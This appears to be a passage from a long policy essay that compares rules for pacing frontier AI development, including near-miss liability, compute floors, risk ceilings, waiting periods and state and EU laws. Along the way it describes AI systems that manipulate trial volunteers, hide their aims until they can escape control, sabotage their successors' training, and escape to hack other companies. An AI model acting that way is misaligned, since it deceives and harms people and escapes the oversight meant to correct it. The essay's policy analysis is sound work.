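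This reasoning supports a different rule for each side of the AI debate. In a cost-benefit analysis, expected harm rises evenly with risk, so an increase from 5 to 6 percent is as bad as one from 1 to 2 percent, which favours putting a price on risk. People who think no benefit could justify a risk above some level see harm jump at that level, which favours a limit.

### Making companies pay for near misses

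In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Weil proposes that courts put a price on AI risk through liability. He points out that under US negligence law, a victim must usually prove that the company skipped an established precaution. Courts rarely ask whether the activity itself was worth the danger. After a road accident, for example, they ask whether the driver was speeding, not whether the trip was necessary. An AI company that ran all the standard tests could therefore release a dangerous system and owe nothing. Weil would apply strict liability, which makes people pay for the harm they cause even if they were careful. It already covers people who blast with dynamite or keep tigers.

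Strict liability alone doesn't work for the largest disasters, which would bankrupt the company or leave no court to hear the case. Weil would therefore add punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a company was risking a catastrophe. Suppose an AI system running a drug trial can't find enough volunteers, so it manipulates people into joining, and some of them suffer terrible side effects. The company would pay for those injuries and for the risk that a more cunning system would have hidden its aims until it could escape human control.

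The method depends on how many near misses come before each catastrophe. If there are 1,000, the damages for each can include a thousandth of the catastrophe's cost, so together they can cover a harm 1,000 times as large as a company could insure against, compared with only ten times as large if there are 10. If a company could pay at most $10 billion, damages from 1,000 near misses could cover a loss of $10 trillion, or a million deaths at $10 million each. But at the same rate, the lives of all Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion, and covering their loss would take 340,000 near misses for every catastrophe.

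Weil accepts that liability may not be enough if near misses are rare, and would then consider requiring approval before release. Near misses may well be rare for the most dangerous systems, because a system that could plan a takeover would have reason to behave well until it could succeed. Liability also gives companies little reason to do safety research that their rivals can copy, and governments that build AI themselves are generally immune from lawsuits.

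Putting a price on risk appeals to people who worry about delay because no official decides how long anyone must wait. Weil expects companies to slow down only when the damages they expect to pay come close to the benefits of going ahead. But companies don't collect all the benefits, since a cured patient may gain far more than the treatment costs. A company that paid for all the harm but earned only part of the benefits would wait too long. Courts would also have to estimate how likely a catastrophe had been, which is the same number missing from a cost-benefit analysis.

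### Four ways to slow development

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, prefers limits. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group wants to delay superintelligence to 2040. That plan relies on an international agreement. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, from August 2026, gives four options that the United States could adopt alone:

- Companies temporarily stop improving their best models. The government could enforce this by making them use all their computing power to serve customers.
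- Companies use at least 70 percent of their computing power for customers and at least 25 percent for safety research that they publish. These minimum shares are compute floors.
- Companies do AI research only with the help of models that finished training at least nine months earlier.
- No company may create more than a 1 percent risk of existential catastrophe a month, as judged by outside assessors. This is a risk ceiling.

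The group would start with the pause because it needs the least preparation. It would then move to either the compute floors or the rule on older models, and finally to the risk ceiling, which it considers the best option if the government can run it well.

Compute floors would leave companies about 5 percent of their computing power for making models more capable. Most research improves both safety and capability, so an auditor can't easily tell safety research from capability research. The AI Futures Project would avoid this problem by making companies publish the code and results of their required safety research. A company that used this computing power to make better models would then pay the whole cost and share the results with its competitors. But companies might keep their best code out of safety experiments to protect it, which would make the experiments less useful. The group would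 therefore start with a floor of about 5 percent and raise it once the publication rules worked.

The rule on older models would have the most effect if AI greatly speeds up AI research. People who doubt this will happen have less reason to object, because if they are right, the rule would change little. The rule would also delay the point at which a model could sabotage the training of its successor. To enforce it, auditors would have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research.

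Companies can comply with a risk ceiling without slowing down. They could withdraw a model that tries to pass its own goals to its successor, or use a safer algorithm that needs ten times the computing power. But assessors would have to quantify the risk, and the AI Futures Project notes that existing outside reviews don't do this. Companies would press assessors for low estimates, and a government could use high estimates to punish a company it disliked. Compute floors are harder to abuse because every company faces the same percentages.

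#### Where the 1 percent comes from

The group's example starts when AI can fully automate programming and ends when AI beats top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. With good risk assessment, the United States could lower that chance to about 40 percent and still stay ahead of China. Spread over three companies, that remaining risk comes to roughly 1 percent a month each.

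The AI Futures Project itself calls this limit enormously high. It is about 12 million times the yearly limit that Russell proposed. If three companies each created a 1 percent risk every month, the combined risk would reach 42 percent after 18 months and 59 percent after 30.

The limit is so loose because the group based it on how long the United States could wait before China caught up. The group puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese companies learn so much from American models. So the 1 percent ceiling, though fixed, already includes a trade-off between safety and delay. Someone who rejects such trade-offs would have to ask for a much lower ceiling and accept that China might overtake the United States.

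Others would wait longer before slowing development. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a post on the economics blog Noahpinion, proposes that the government first define when automated AI research becomes a severe risk. It would give companies incentives to move resources elsewhere only after they passed that threshold. This would avoid slowing down too early, but officials would have to recognise the threshold in time.

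### Why slowing down can add risk

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models these options mathematically. In the model, an AI company divides its computing power, which doubles every six months, among customers, research on more capable models and safety research. At full speed, these receive 45, 50 and 5 percent respectively. As in the AI Futures Project's example, the company needs 18 months to get from automated programming to AI that beats top experts.

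The danger at any moment is the hazard rate, the chance per month of a catastrophe given that none has happened yet. Part of it comes from operating the current model, which might act against its developers in any month that it runs. The rest comes from training a stronger model whose behaviour nobody knows yet. In the model, the hazard rate is

(h + k × v) × e^(−S)

Here h is the monthly hazard from operating the current model, k is the hazard from each step up in capability, and v is the number of steps per month. S is the stock of safety knowledge. Each addition of 0.69 to S halves the hazard rate.

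A company that develops AI half as fast takes the same steps but operates dangerous models for twice as long. Suppose each of 10 steps adds 0.02 to the total hazard and each month of operation adds 0.01. Taking 10 months gives a total hazard of 0.30, or a 26 percent chance of catastrophe, while taking 20 months gives 0.40, or 33 percent. Slowing down helps only if the extra months produce enough safety knowledge to make up for the longer exposure.

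In Gan's simulations, if safety research achieves nothing, compute floors that delay AI by a year raise the risk of catastrophe from 75 to about 80 percent. The rule on older models raises it to 92 percent, because most of the time it adds comes late, when the models are most dangerous.

An early pause is an exception. Stopping for the first 12 months lowers the risk by almost 5 points even if safety research is useless, because computing power keeps growing during the pause and the company later passes through the most dangerous levels faster. This assumes that taking a step quickly doesn't make it riskier. The AI Futures Project shares Bostrom's worry that a sudden jump after a pause would be dangerous.

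The next table shows the risk of catastrophe if safety research is as productive as Gan assumes, and if it is a quarter as productive. Gan adjusted each rule, except the one without a slowdown, to delay some level of capability by a year.

| Rule | Risk at the assumed productivity | Risk at a quarter of it |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 75% | 75% |
| Compute floors | 16% | 60% |
| Pause, with research computing power moved to safety | 20% | 54% |
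| Pause, with all computing power for customers | 63% | 69% |
| Research only with older models | 68% | 87% |
| Risk ceiling | 65% | 99% |
| More safety research at customers' expense, no slowdown | 46% | 68% |

The rules that work best move a lot of computing power into safety research early. The risk ceiling does surprisingly badly because the simulated company develops at full speed until it reaches the ceiling after 13 months. It then slows down just enough to comply, and spends more than a year at the highest hazard the rule allows. A company that prepared for the ceiling from the start would do much better.

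### Keeping a risk ceiling and a deadline together

Gan asks when a government can promise both to keep the danger under a ceiling and to limit the delay to a year. In his example, the ceiling is a hazard rate of 4.9 percent a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent each. Each level of capability must arrive no more than 12 months late, since a rival could overtake at any level. The 18 months of development can therefore stretch to 30 at most.

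Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a hazard rate of 2.82 a month, so a catastrophe would come after 11 days on average. That is 57 times the ceiling. Safety research has to halve the hazard about 5.8 times to bring it down that far. Even with all of the company's computing power, each halving takes almost three months at the assumed productivity. The minimum time is

ln(57) / (0.236 × a) months

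where a is safety productivity relative to the assumed value, and 0.236 is the most safety knowledge the company can add in a month. When a is 1, the company needs at least 17.2 months, which fits within the 30 it has. If safety research is half as productive, it needs 34 months and has to break one of the promises. The lowest productivity at which both can hold is 17.2 divided by 30, or 0.57 of the assumed value.

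Each halving of the risk takes equally long in the model, so a far stricter ceiling adds relatively little time. Russell's limit of one in 100 million a year is about 60 million times stricter than this ceiling, but a company could reach it in about 93 months. Reaching it within the 30-month deadline would require safety research to be three times as productive as Gan assumes. Nobody knows whether progress would continue at that pace, since the last problems may be much harder than the first.

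#### Doing safety research first

The 0.57 is a minimum, because it leaves no computing power for building the AI. Gan therefore tests a plan that a company could follow. For the first 12 months, the company uses all its computing power for safety research. It then develops AI along the original 18-month path. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so it can match the original pace with 12.5 percent of that power instead of 50 percent, and it uses the rest for more safety research.

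This plan keeps both promises if safety productivity is at least 0.69 times the assumed value. The risk of catastrophe is 8 percent at that minimum and 2 percent at the assumed productivity, compared with 75 percent at full speed in the main scenario. Nobody has shown whether any plan would work if productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69 times the assumed value.

Under this plan, customers get nothing for 30 months. They lose all of the AI's value in the first two years and 13 percent of its value over five years. A government that could rule out any productivity below the assumed value could instead use a plan with 7.5 months of safety research first and some service to customers after that. Customers would then lose about half of the two-year value and 4 percent of the five-year value, and the risk would still be 8 percent.

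Gan doesn't convert lost services and lower risk into one unit, but in the earlier example of AI that halves the death rate, a year's delay was as bad as half a percentage point of extinction risk. The safety-first plan lowers the risk of catastrophe by 67 percentage points. Even if the risk at full speed were 5 percent, the same proportional cut would lower it to about 0.5 percent, which would easily justify a year's delay. If the risk were only 0.38 percent, the superforecasters' figure, the cut would be too small to justify the delay.

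#### What a monthly ceiling guarantees

Limiting the hazard in each month only weakly limits the total risk. Thirty months at Gan's ceiling could add up to a 77 percent chance of catastrophe, slightly above the 75 percent at full speed. The safety-first plan does much better only because its hazard is far below the ceiling most of the time. A government could instead cap the total hazard over the whole period, which would directly limit the probability of catastrophe.

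The ceiling also makes the length of the delay unpredictable. In the simulations, the company that slows down only when it reaches the ceiling falls 12 months behind at the assumed productivity of safety research, 25 months behind at half that productivity and 52 months behind at a quarter. With compute floors, the dates stay the same whatever safety research achieves, but the risk varies. This is Weitzman's choice again, with delay in place of cost and risk in place of quantity.

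### How much the numbers depend on judgement

All the main inputs are guesses. The 18 months, the 75 and 40 percent risks, the three companies and the one-year deadline come from the AI Futures Project's example, which the group offered as an illustration. Gan chose most of the others, including how computing power is divided and how quickly the returns from extra safety research diminish. He says the results show what these judgements imply and are not estimates.

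The productivity of safety research matters most, and nobody has measured it. Gan infers it from the AI Futures Project's 40 percent risk figure by assuming that the figure applies after a 12-month pause in which safety research kept its usual 5 percent of computing power. Under that assumption, a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3 percent of all later danger.

This is a generous reading, because the AI Futures Project was describing a system that would push companies to do more for safety. If its 40 percent instead described a year in which all computing power went to safety research, safety productivity would be only about 0.37 times Gan's value, too low to keep both promises. The 8 percent risk under the safety-first plan is therefore much less certain than the reasoning about ceilings and deadlines.

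Changing other inputs has little effect on the productivity needed to keep both promises. When Gan reran the scenario with full-speed risks of 25, 10 and 5 percent, the required productivity stayed at 0.57 because he lowered the ceiling along with the risk. If development takes 36 months at full speed instead of 18, the requirement falls slightly, to 0.50, but customers then lose 43 percent of the five-year value under the safety-first plan.

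The results also depend on whether early safety research still helps with later models. If half of the knowledge is lost, the safety-first plan works only when productivity is above the assumed value. This matters for Bostrom's advice to build the system quickly and pause late. In Gan's main case, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the risk from 75 to 15 percent, and no later pause does better. This holds even if stronger models make safety research three times as productive. If half of the early knowledge is also lost, the best pause starts after nine months, but it lowers the risk only to 27 percent, compared with 30 percent for an immediate pause. Under a risk ceiling, a late pause may also come after the company has exceeded the limit.

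The model leaves out money. In the model, computing power doubles every six months under any rule, even when the company has had no customers for two years. In reality, investors might stop paying for new chips, and an eighth of the company's computing power would then be too little to develop AI at the original pace. The model also assumes that the company obeys the rule and that the danger ends once AI beats the top experts.

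### Where the computing power should come from

Safety research can get more computing power by taking it from customers or from work on more capable models. Taking it from customers doesn't delay AI progress, and Gan found in the companion paper that it can lower the risk from 75 to 51 percent if most of the safety research comes early. Keeping safety's share at about 15 percent throughout, instead of the usual 5 percent, would take just as much computing power from customers but lower the risk only to 58 percent.

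Without any delay, the risk would still be 30 percent even if customers gave up 69 percent of the services they would otherwise get during the 18 months. A delay of less than three months would lower the risk to 21 percent with the same loss to customers. On these assumptions, a government that refuses any delay misses a large improvement in safety.

Which source is better to draw on depends on how much computing power customers can use once development is finished. The company then no longer needs computing power to make models more capable. If customers can use most of what this frees, finishing sooner is worth a lot to them, so it is better to take computing power from them now than to delay the finish. Gan puts the dividing line at 63.5 percent of all computing power. If customers would end up with a smaller share than that, it is better to slow research.

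The dividing line is sensitive to the share of computing power a company uses for capability research. If that share is above 64 percent, slowing the research is cheaper whatever happens afterwards. Gan cites accounts in which Anthropic spent at least 73 percent of its computing budget in early 2026 on uses other than serving paying customers. That would favor slowing research, but the figure includes free users and internal use, so the true research share could be below 64 percent.

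Regulators could set these shares without knowing how productive safety research is. Across the cases Gan tested, a rule that fixed the shares in advance came within 0.15 percentage points of the best choice a fully informed regulator could make from the same set of rules. The exception was safety research that also made models more capable, where the fixed rule could be almost 6 points worse. Auditors would therefore need to know what safety research does, and company records are poor. Anthropic's estimate that about 6 percent of its research computing power went to safety rests on rough labels from a single week.

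### A speed limit that changes with the evidence

The rules described so far assume that the regulator knows roughly what the company knows. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) ask how to regulate a company that may know more. Their model combines learning by waiting, which Acemoglu and Lensman studied, with learning by using the technology, which Gans studied. In the model, a company can't undo an expansion, and it either cares less than society about the harm or gains more from success.

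The best rule in their model is an adaptive speed limit. At each date, given what it has learned so far, the regulator works out how far it would expand the technology if it were in charge and forbids the company to go further. For example, a regulator might allow a million users this year and ten million next year if no serious harm appears. The company pays no tax or fee below the limit.

This rule has the best worst-case guarantee of any that Koh and Sanguanmoo consider, including taxes. Society does at least as well on average as if the regulator had run the technology itself, however the company learns and however much keener it is than society to take risks. If the company always expands to the limit, it does exactly what the regulator would have done. If it stops short, it must have private evidence that going slowly is worthwhile, and society, being less keen to expand, would want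 to go slowly too. Under a tax, a company that was confident enough could pay and go ahead.

The "worst case" here means the least favourable assumptions about the company, not the worst outcome for humanity. A catastrophe can still happen under the speed limit if the evidence looks good until it is too late. The regulator in the model sets the limit by weighing expected gains against expected losses, so a firm limit on companies can result from a cost-benefit calculation.

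Koh and Sanguanmoo also show that, of the rules with this guarantee, the speed limit is the only one the regulator would have no reason to abandon later. That could help a government resist pressure from companies. But to calculate the limit, the regulator needs to know how likely the technology is to be dangerous and what evidence to expect if it is. For superintelligence, those probabilities are missing. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

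### What gives way when the numbers are wrong

The table compares the rules by what they leave uncertain.

| Rule | What it fixes | What varies | What someone must measure | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damages for near misses | The price of creating a risk | Risk and delay | How bad a near miss could have been | Near misses are rare, or the company can't pay |
| Pause | The most capable model | Risk from existing models | Whether anyone is training a better one | Progress jumps when the pause ends |
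| Compute floors | Shares of computing power | Risk | What the computers are doing | Safety research achieves little |
| Research only with older models | The age of the models that help with research | Risk | Which uses count as AI research | Development slows most when models are most dangerous |
| Risk ceiling | The hazard rate | Delay | The hazard rate itself | The company stays just under the ceiling for years |
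| Development deadline | The longest delay | Risk | When AI would have arrived without the rule | The company launches before the system is safe |
| Adaptive speed limit | The largest expansion at each date | How far the company goes below it | Evidence of danger so far | Warnings come too late |

Someone who weighs safety against delay has good reason to prefer compute floors with a deadline, because the delay is known in advance and officials can change the required shares of compute as they learn how well safety research works. The rules could also include damages for near misses, to cover accidents that a company can afford to pay for.

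Someone who rejects the trade needs a risk ceiling, preferably on the total risk, and can't accept a deadline that overrides it. They must also accept a delay of unknown length, which would never end if safety research achieved nothing.

A law could include both a ceiling and a deadline, as in Gan's example, but it should state which one to relax if both can't be met. If officials found that safety research was only half as productive as they had assumed, they would have to extend the deadline from 30 months to at least 34, or raise the ceiling from 4.9 to at least 8.2 percent a month. If the law doesn't specify which, they will have to choose when companies are close to finishing and a rival may be close behind.

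## How governments and companies have weighed safety against speed

The US government has a procedure for weighing the costs and benefits of a new rule, but almost none for weighing a decision to make no rule. An agency that makes a rule has to collect data, give reasons, take public comments and prepare for a lawsuit, and Livermore points out that it avoids all of this by doing nothing. Courts can in theory order an agency to act after an unreasonable delay, but they require so much from the people suing that the power is nearly useless.

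This would matter less if agencies tended to regulate too much, because White House review would then cut their rules back to the worthwhile ones. Livermore, writing in 2022, doubts that they do, especially with catastrophic risks. No agency then had the leading role on AI that the EPA has on pollution. Most of the people whom a catastrophe would harm can't vote in US elections, because they live abroad or haven't been born. Politicians also think in years or decades. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of an asteroid strike adds up to about 5 percent over 50,000 years, but it is tiny over one term of office.

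### A catastrophic risk review

Livermore's remedy, published by the Legal Priorities Project, is a catastrophic risk review. OIRA would lead several agencies in looking for dangers that the government was neglecting. They would ask the public for suggestions at least once and compare the costs and benefits of possible responses, including research funding and new legislation. The first review would work through a backlog, and later ones would keep the work up to date.

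OIRA has pushed agencies to act before. Under President George W. Bush, it sent them a dozen "prompt letters", including one to urge the FDA to move ahead with labels for trans fat. Under President Obama, it had agencies re-examine their existing rules, and they found several hundred changes that were expected to save billions of dollars. Livermore concedes that the results weren't overwhelming and that both efforts may have taken staff away from better projects. OIRA is also short of staff, so a new review would need more money from Congress.

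Without good probability estimates, a cost-benefit review of AI could probably justify cheap measures but couldn't determine whether a long delay was worthwhile. Officials would still have to explain a decision to do nothing, which they don't have to do now.

### State disclosure laws

Since 2022 several governments have acted on advanced AI, mostly through channels that OIRA doesn't review. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report incidents and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 adds yearly independent audits from 2028, a requirement that the law firm Morrison Foerster describes as a first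 for a US state.

Anthropic supported all three laws. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, explains that in 2023 and 2024 AI seemed likely to become dangerous, but nobody knew what form the danger would take or how to test for it. Detailed rules might have created pointless work and missed the main risk. Disclosure would produce evidence that legislators could later use to write narrower and stricter laws.

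The same reasoning lets a US agency treat waiting for better information as one of its options. Waiting works if the evidence arrives before the danger does. By June 2026 Amodei thought the risks were clearly present and disclosure was no longer enough, and he worried that governments were at least a year behind.

SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage. Developers have to describe how they assess such risks, but the law doesn't assign a value to a catastrophe or set a maximum probability for one, and it puts 51 deaths in the same category as human extinction. The fines are also far too small to discourage risk-taking. New York's $1 million fine is a tenth of the value of one statistical life, and 0.2 percent of $500 million, the yearly revenue at which its law starts to apply.

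The federal requirement to compare costs with benefits doesn't cover state laws. California's legislature estimates what a bill will cost the state's own budget, which is a much narrower question. A rough calculation suggests that the three laws would easily pass a cost-benefit test. If they cost companies $100 million a year, a year of compliance would need to lower the risk of extinction by only 3 in 100 million to justify its cost, counting only American lives. Even someone who put that risk at 0.12 percent would need the laws to remove only one part in 40,000 of it. The laws also delay development very little, so the harder argument about delay doesn't arise.

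### Federal access and the withdrawn models

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and they didn't return until 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

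A presidential order isn't an agency rule, and a demand aimed at one company usually isn't either. The government can therefore take a leading model off the market without the full cost-benefit analysis required for a $100 million regulation, even if the withdrawal costs the company and its customers more than $100 million.

Outsiders also can't easily see how officials weighed the danger. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Politico report in which AI executives who had backed Trump's deregulation called the ad hoc crackdown worse than anything President Biden had proposed. With a published limit, even a strict one, a company at least knows in advance what it has to achieve.

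Amodei welcomed the June order as a small step. He compares advanced AI to cars, airplanes and drugs, and wants the government to block or reverse the release of any model that doesn't meet high safety standards. Such a rule would delay products more than research, because a company could keep using an unreleased model to build the next one.

### The European Union

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical "high-risk" system worth about €170,000, and that verification would cost the supplier another €3,000 to €7,500. Together, these costs equal 5 to 9 percent of the system's price.

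These figures don't help in assessing rules for superintelligence because they describe ordinary products, such as software for screening job applicants. Legislators added the rules for general-purpose models later. The figures also leave out the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe and the cost of delaying cures.

The later rules require developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The EU's voluntary 2025 code of practice lists loss of control as one of these. Each company that signs the code proposes its own fixed limit on acceptable risk in advance and promises not to go ahead if the risk is above it. Penalties under the rules are much larger than New York's. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600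 million.

### The employees' letter

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development, according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the tools were for use if slowing down ever became necessary. The employees didn't ask for an immediate slowdown.

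This is close to Carlsmith's argument for building brakes. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces a statement in which OpenAI backed the effort. The company thought AI progress might at some point become so fast that the world would need to pace it.

A week before the letter, OpenAI disclosed that its escaped agents had hacked at least two other companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Sam Altman as saying that development might have to slow so that society could "harden" against new capabilities. Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports that in September Altman also argued that OpenAI must base its pace on safety rather than business pressure.

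Others didn't want to wait for the federal government. A September letter on the New York State Assembly's website (2026) called on the companies to negotiate a joint pacing agreement immediately and let outsiders verify it, because AI was likely to advance faster than legislation. But competitors that agree to hold back their products may break antitrust law. Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and would need the government's support.

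### Amodei's case for slowing down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explains that two developments persuaded him to call for a slowdown that month. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The OpenAI agents had also behaved like a devoted collective, attacking targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

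Amodei weighs the dangers of advanced AI against the harm of delaying it. He expects AI to cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But he thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time to make their systems safe.

In his view, the pause some people proposed in 2023 made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much. He compares studying them to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Bostrom also favours a late pause, although early safety research did at least as well in most of Gan's simulations.

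Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned this into an outline for legislation on 30 November:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they started training a frontier model or using it internally.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine the models.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access that employees have.
- Companies would wait before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could extend it substantially.
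- The government could block training or use of a model that reached certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety.

Amodei still rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might develop powerful AI first. He also believes that the benefits are great and that developers can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe safe development was impossible.

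He also objects to treating AI as a gamble with fixed odds, because people's choices change the odds. This is a fair criticism of calculations that compare only launching now with never launching. It doesn't apply to the models of spending and waiting by Jones and Bostrom, in which safety work lowers the risk.

His standard for blocking a model, which Lifland quotes, is an "unacceptable risk to the public". Two officials could accept that standard and still disagree about whether a 1 percent risk is unacceptable. The requirement for matching improvements in safety is also weaker than it may sound, because the danger stays the same if safety only keeps up with capability.

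Hours later OpenAI published its own position, *People must remain in control of the future*. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, want to keep building smarter AI but limit how capable it becomes relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate "sufficient safeguards" before passing each new threshold (quoted in Deutscher, 2026, *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts*), though someone still has to decide what is sufficient. Like Russell, they put the burden of proof on the developer. They justify the limit by people's right to control their future, which doesn't depend on how many people would die because of a delay.

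### How much time the wait would buy

A waiting period slows development by less than its length might suggest, because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse, while the new one sits idle. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 60-day wait after every new model would delay superintelligence by about four months in total.

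Lifland estimates that waits of 60 to 90 days would delay AI that beats top experts by three and a half to five months, assuming the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is large. The two estimates are similar partly because both come from the AI Futures Project's model, so they don't confirm each other.

The table shows how much extinction risk would be as bad as such delays. It uses the earlier example of AI that would halve the death rate, in which a year's delay is as bad as half a percentage point of extinction risk.

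| Measure | Estimated delay to advanced AI | Cut in extinction risk needed to justify it |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in training one model | 2 to 3 days | about 0.003 points |
| 14-day wait after each new model | 37 days | 0.05 points |
| 60-day wait after each new model | 126 days | 0.17 points |
| The longer period Amodei hoped for in September | 1 to 2 years | 0.5 to 1 point |

If the 60-day wait removes about a thirtieth of the risk, it is worth accepting for someone who puts the risk at 5 percent but not for someone who puts it at 0.12 percent.

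On Amodei's estimate of 25 percent, a two-year delay would be worthwhile even if it removed only a twenty-fifth of the danger, so a cost-benefit test would support a delay of far more than 60 to 90 days. Competition is a more plausible reason to keep the delay short than the deaths it would cause. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, reports Amodei's observation that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. A four-month delay fits within that lead over China, but a two-year delay is longer than the lead.

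In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) rejects this kind of compromise. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. After the September essay, he thought Amodei was offering to slow to 50, but the November details made it look more like 85. He thinks the driver has to stop. Slowing down would still help if the driver could use the extra time to find the edge, so the value of four months depends largely on how much safety research they would make possible.

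In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) criticises Amodei for asserting, with little argument, that careful work and moderate caution can make the risk very small. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems, but doubts that they will do the same for superintelligence.

### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the November plan regulatory capture, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). Regulatory capture is when an industry shapes rules for its own benefit, for example to keep out new competitors. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) also describes a chilly reception for the proposals outside Anthropic, although leaders of rival companies called for limits of their own the same day.

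Sacks thinks companies that are worried can slow down on their own. He prefers product liability to a system of government approval, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he suggested that fears about AI were "becoming a panic".

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, shares the suspicion but draws the opposite conclusion. Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed slowing it down. Karpf thinks the public should therefore take more control over AI companies, because an industry that competes for market share shouldn't regulate itself.

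Some details of the plan are evidence against the charge of regulatory capture. The rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, so small startups would be exempt. A waiting period also hurts the company with the best new model most, since rivals can catch up in the meantime. Amodei would let states pass stricter laws and would keep companies liable for harm even if they complied with every rule. A company looking for protection would more likely ask the government to block stricter state laws and shield compliant companies from liability.

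Audits and resident evaluators would still burden a new challenger more than they would Anthropic. Livermore notes that companies seek rules that hurt their competitors but also lobby to avoid regulation altogether, so their support for a rule is weak evidence either way. Even if a rule is profitable for its author, its benefits can exceed its costs.

Under Sacks's alternative, companies would still race each other, and a company that sincerely wants everyone to slow down could lose by slowing down alone. Amodei doesn't think liability is enough to ensure safety, and wants regulation as well.

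### President Trump's condition about China

In September Trump had no interest in slowing AI, according to *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026), which described agreement on federal regulation that year as almost unimaginable. In early November Reuters reported that Trump didn't mind guardrails as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China. Later that month, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation".

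Trump's condition about China resembles a development deadline set by a rival's progress instead of a date. The 60-day wait could probably meet that condition, but a slowdown of many years could not unless China slowed down too.

The United States has some control over this limit. Amodei argues that it can restrain China in other ways, such as stricter export controls on chips, and that it has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. If export controls lengthened that lead, Trump's condition would allow a longer delay.

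### Pauses that companies have chosen

Altman said the July break-in forced OpenAI to pause training. OpenAI and Anthropic have since announced further pauses:

| Company and date | What stopped | Length | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Some training by trial and reward | Two weeks | Concerns about security and alignment |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training and testing of its most capable models | 11 days | A research model had gained limited internet access |
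| Anthropic, November 2026 | The start of training for its next model | At least six weeks, to January | Time to improve safety and security |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | General release of new frontier models | Until its filters against misuse improve | Safety measures had to keep up with development |

Harrison Dupré reported the August pause in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* (2026), and OpenAI described the September pause in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). According to Deutscher, OpenAI has also delayed its next flagship model. Eadicicco covers the pause in Anthropic's releases in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

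OpenAI's September pause followed a specific failure, but Amodei denies that any incident, or credible concern about one, led to Anthropic's training delay. Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. The company is treating safety as a condition for going ahead, but it decides for itself whether it has met that condition.

Anthropic has given up some research effort. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the company has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and is moving more than 100 others. In return, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), the delay helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. The count doesn't show how serious the issues were.

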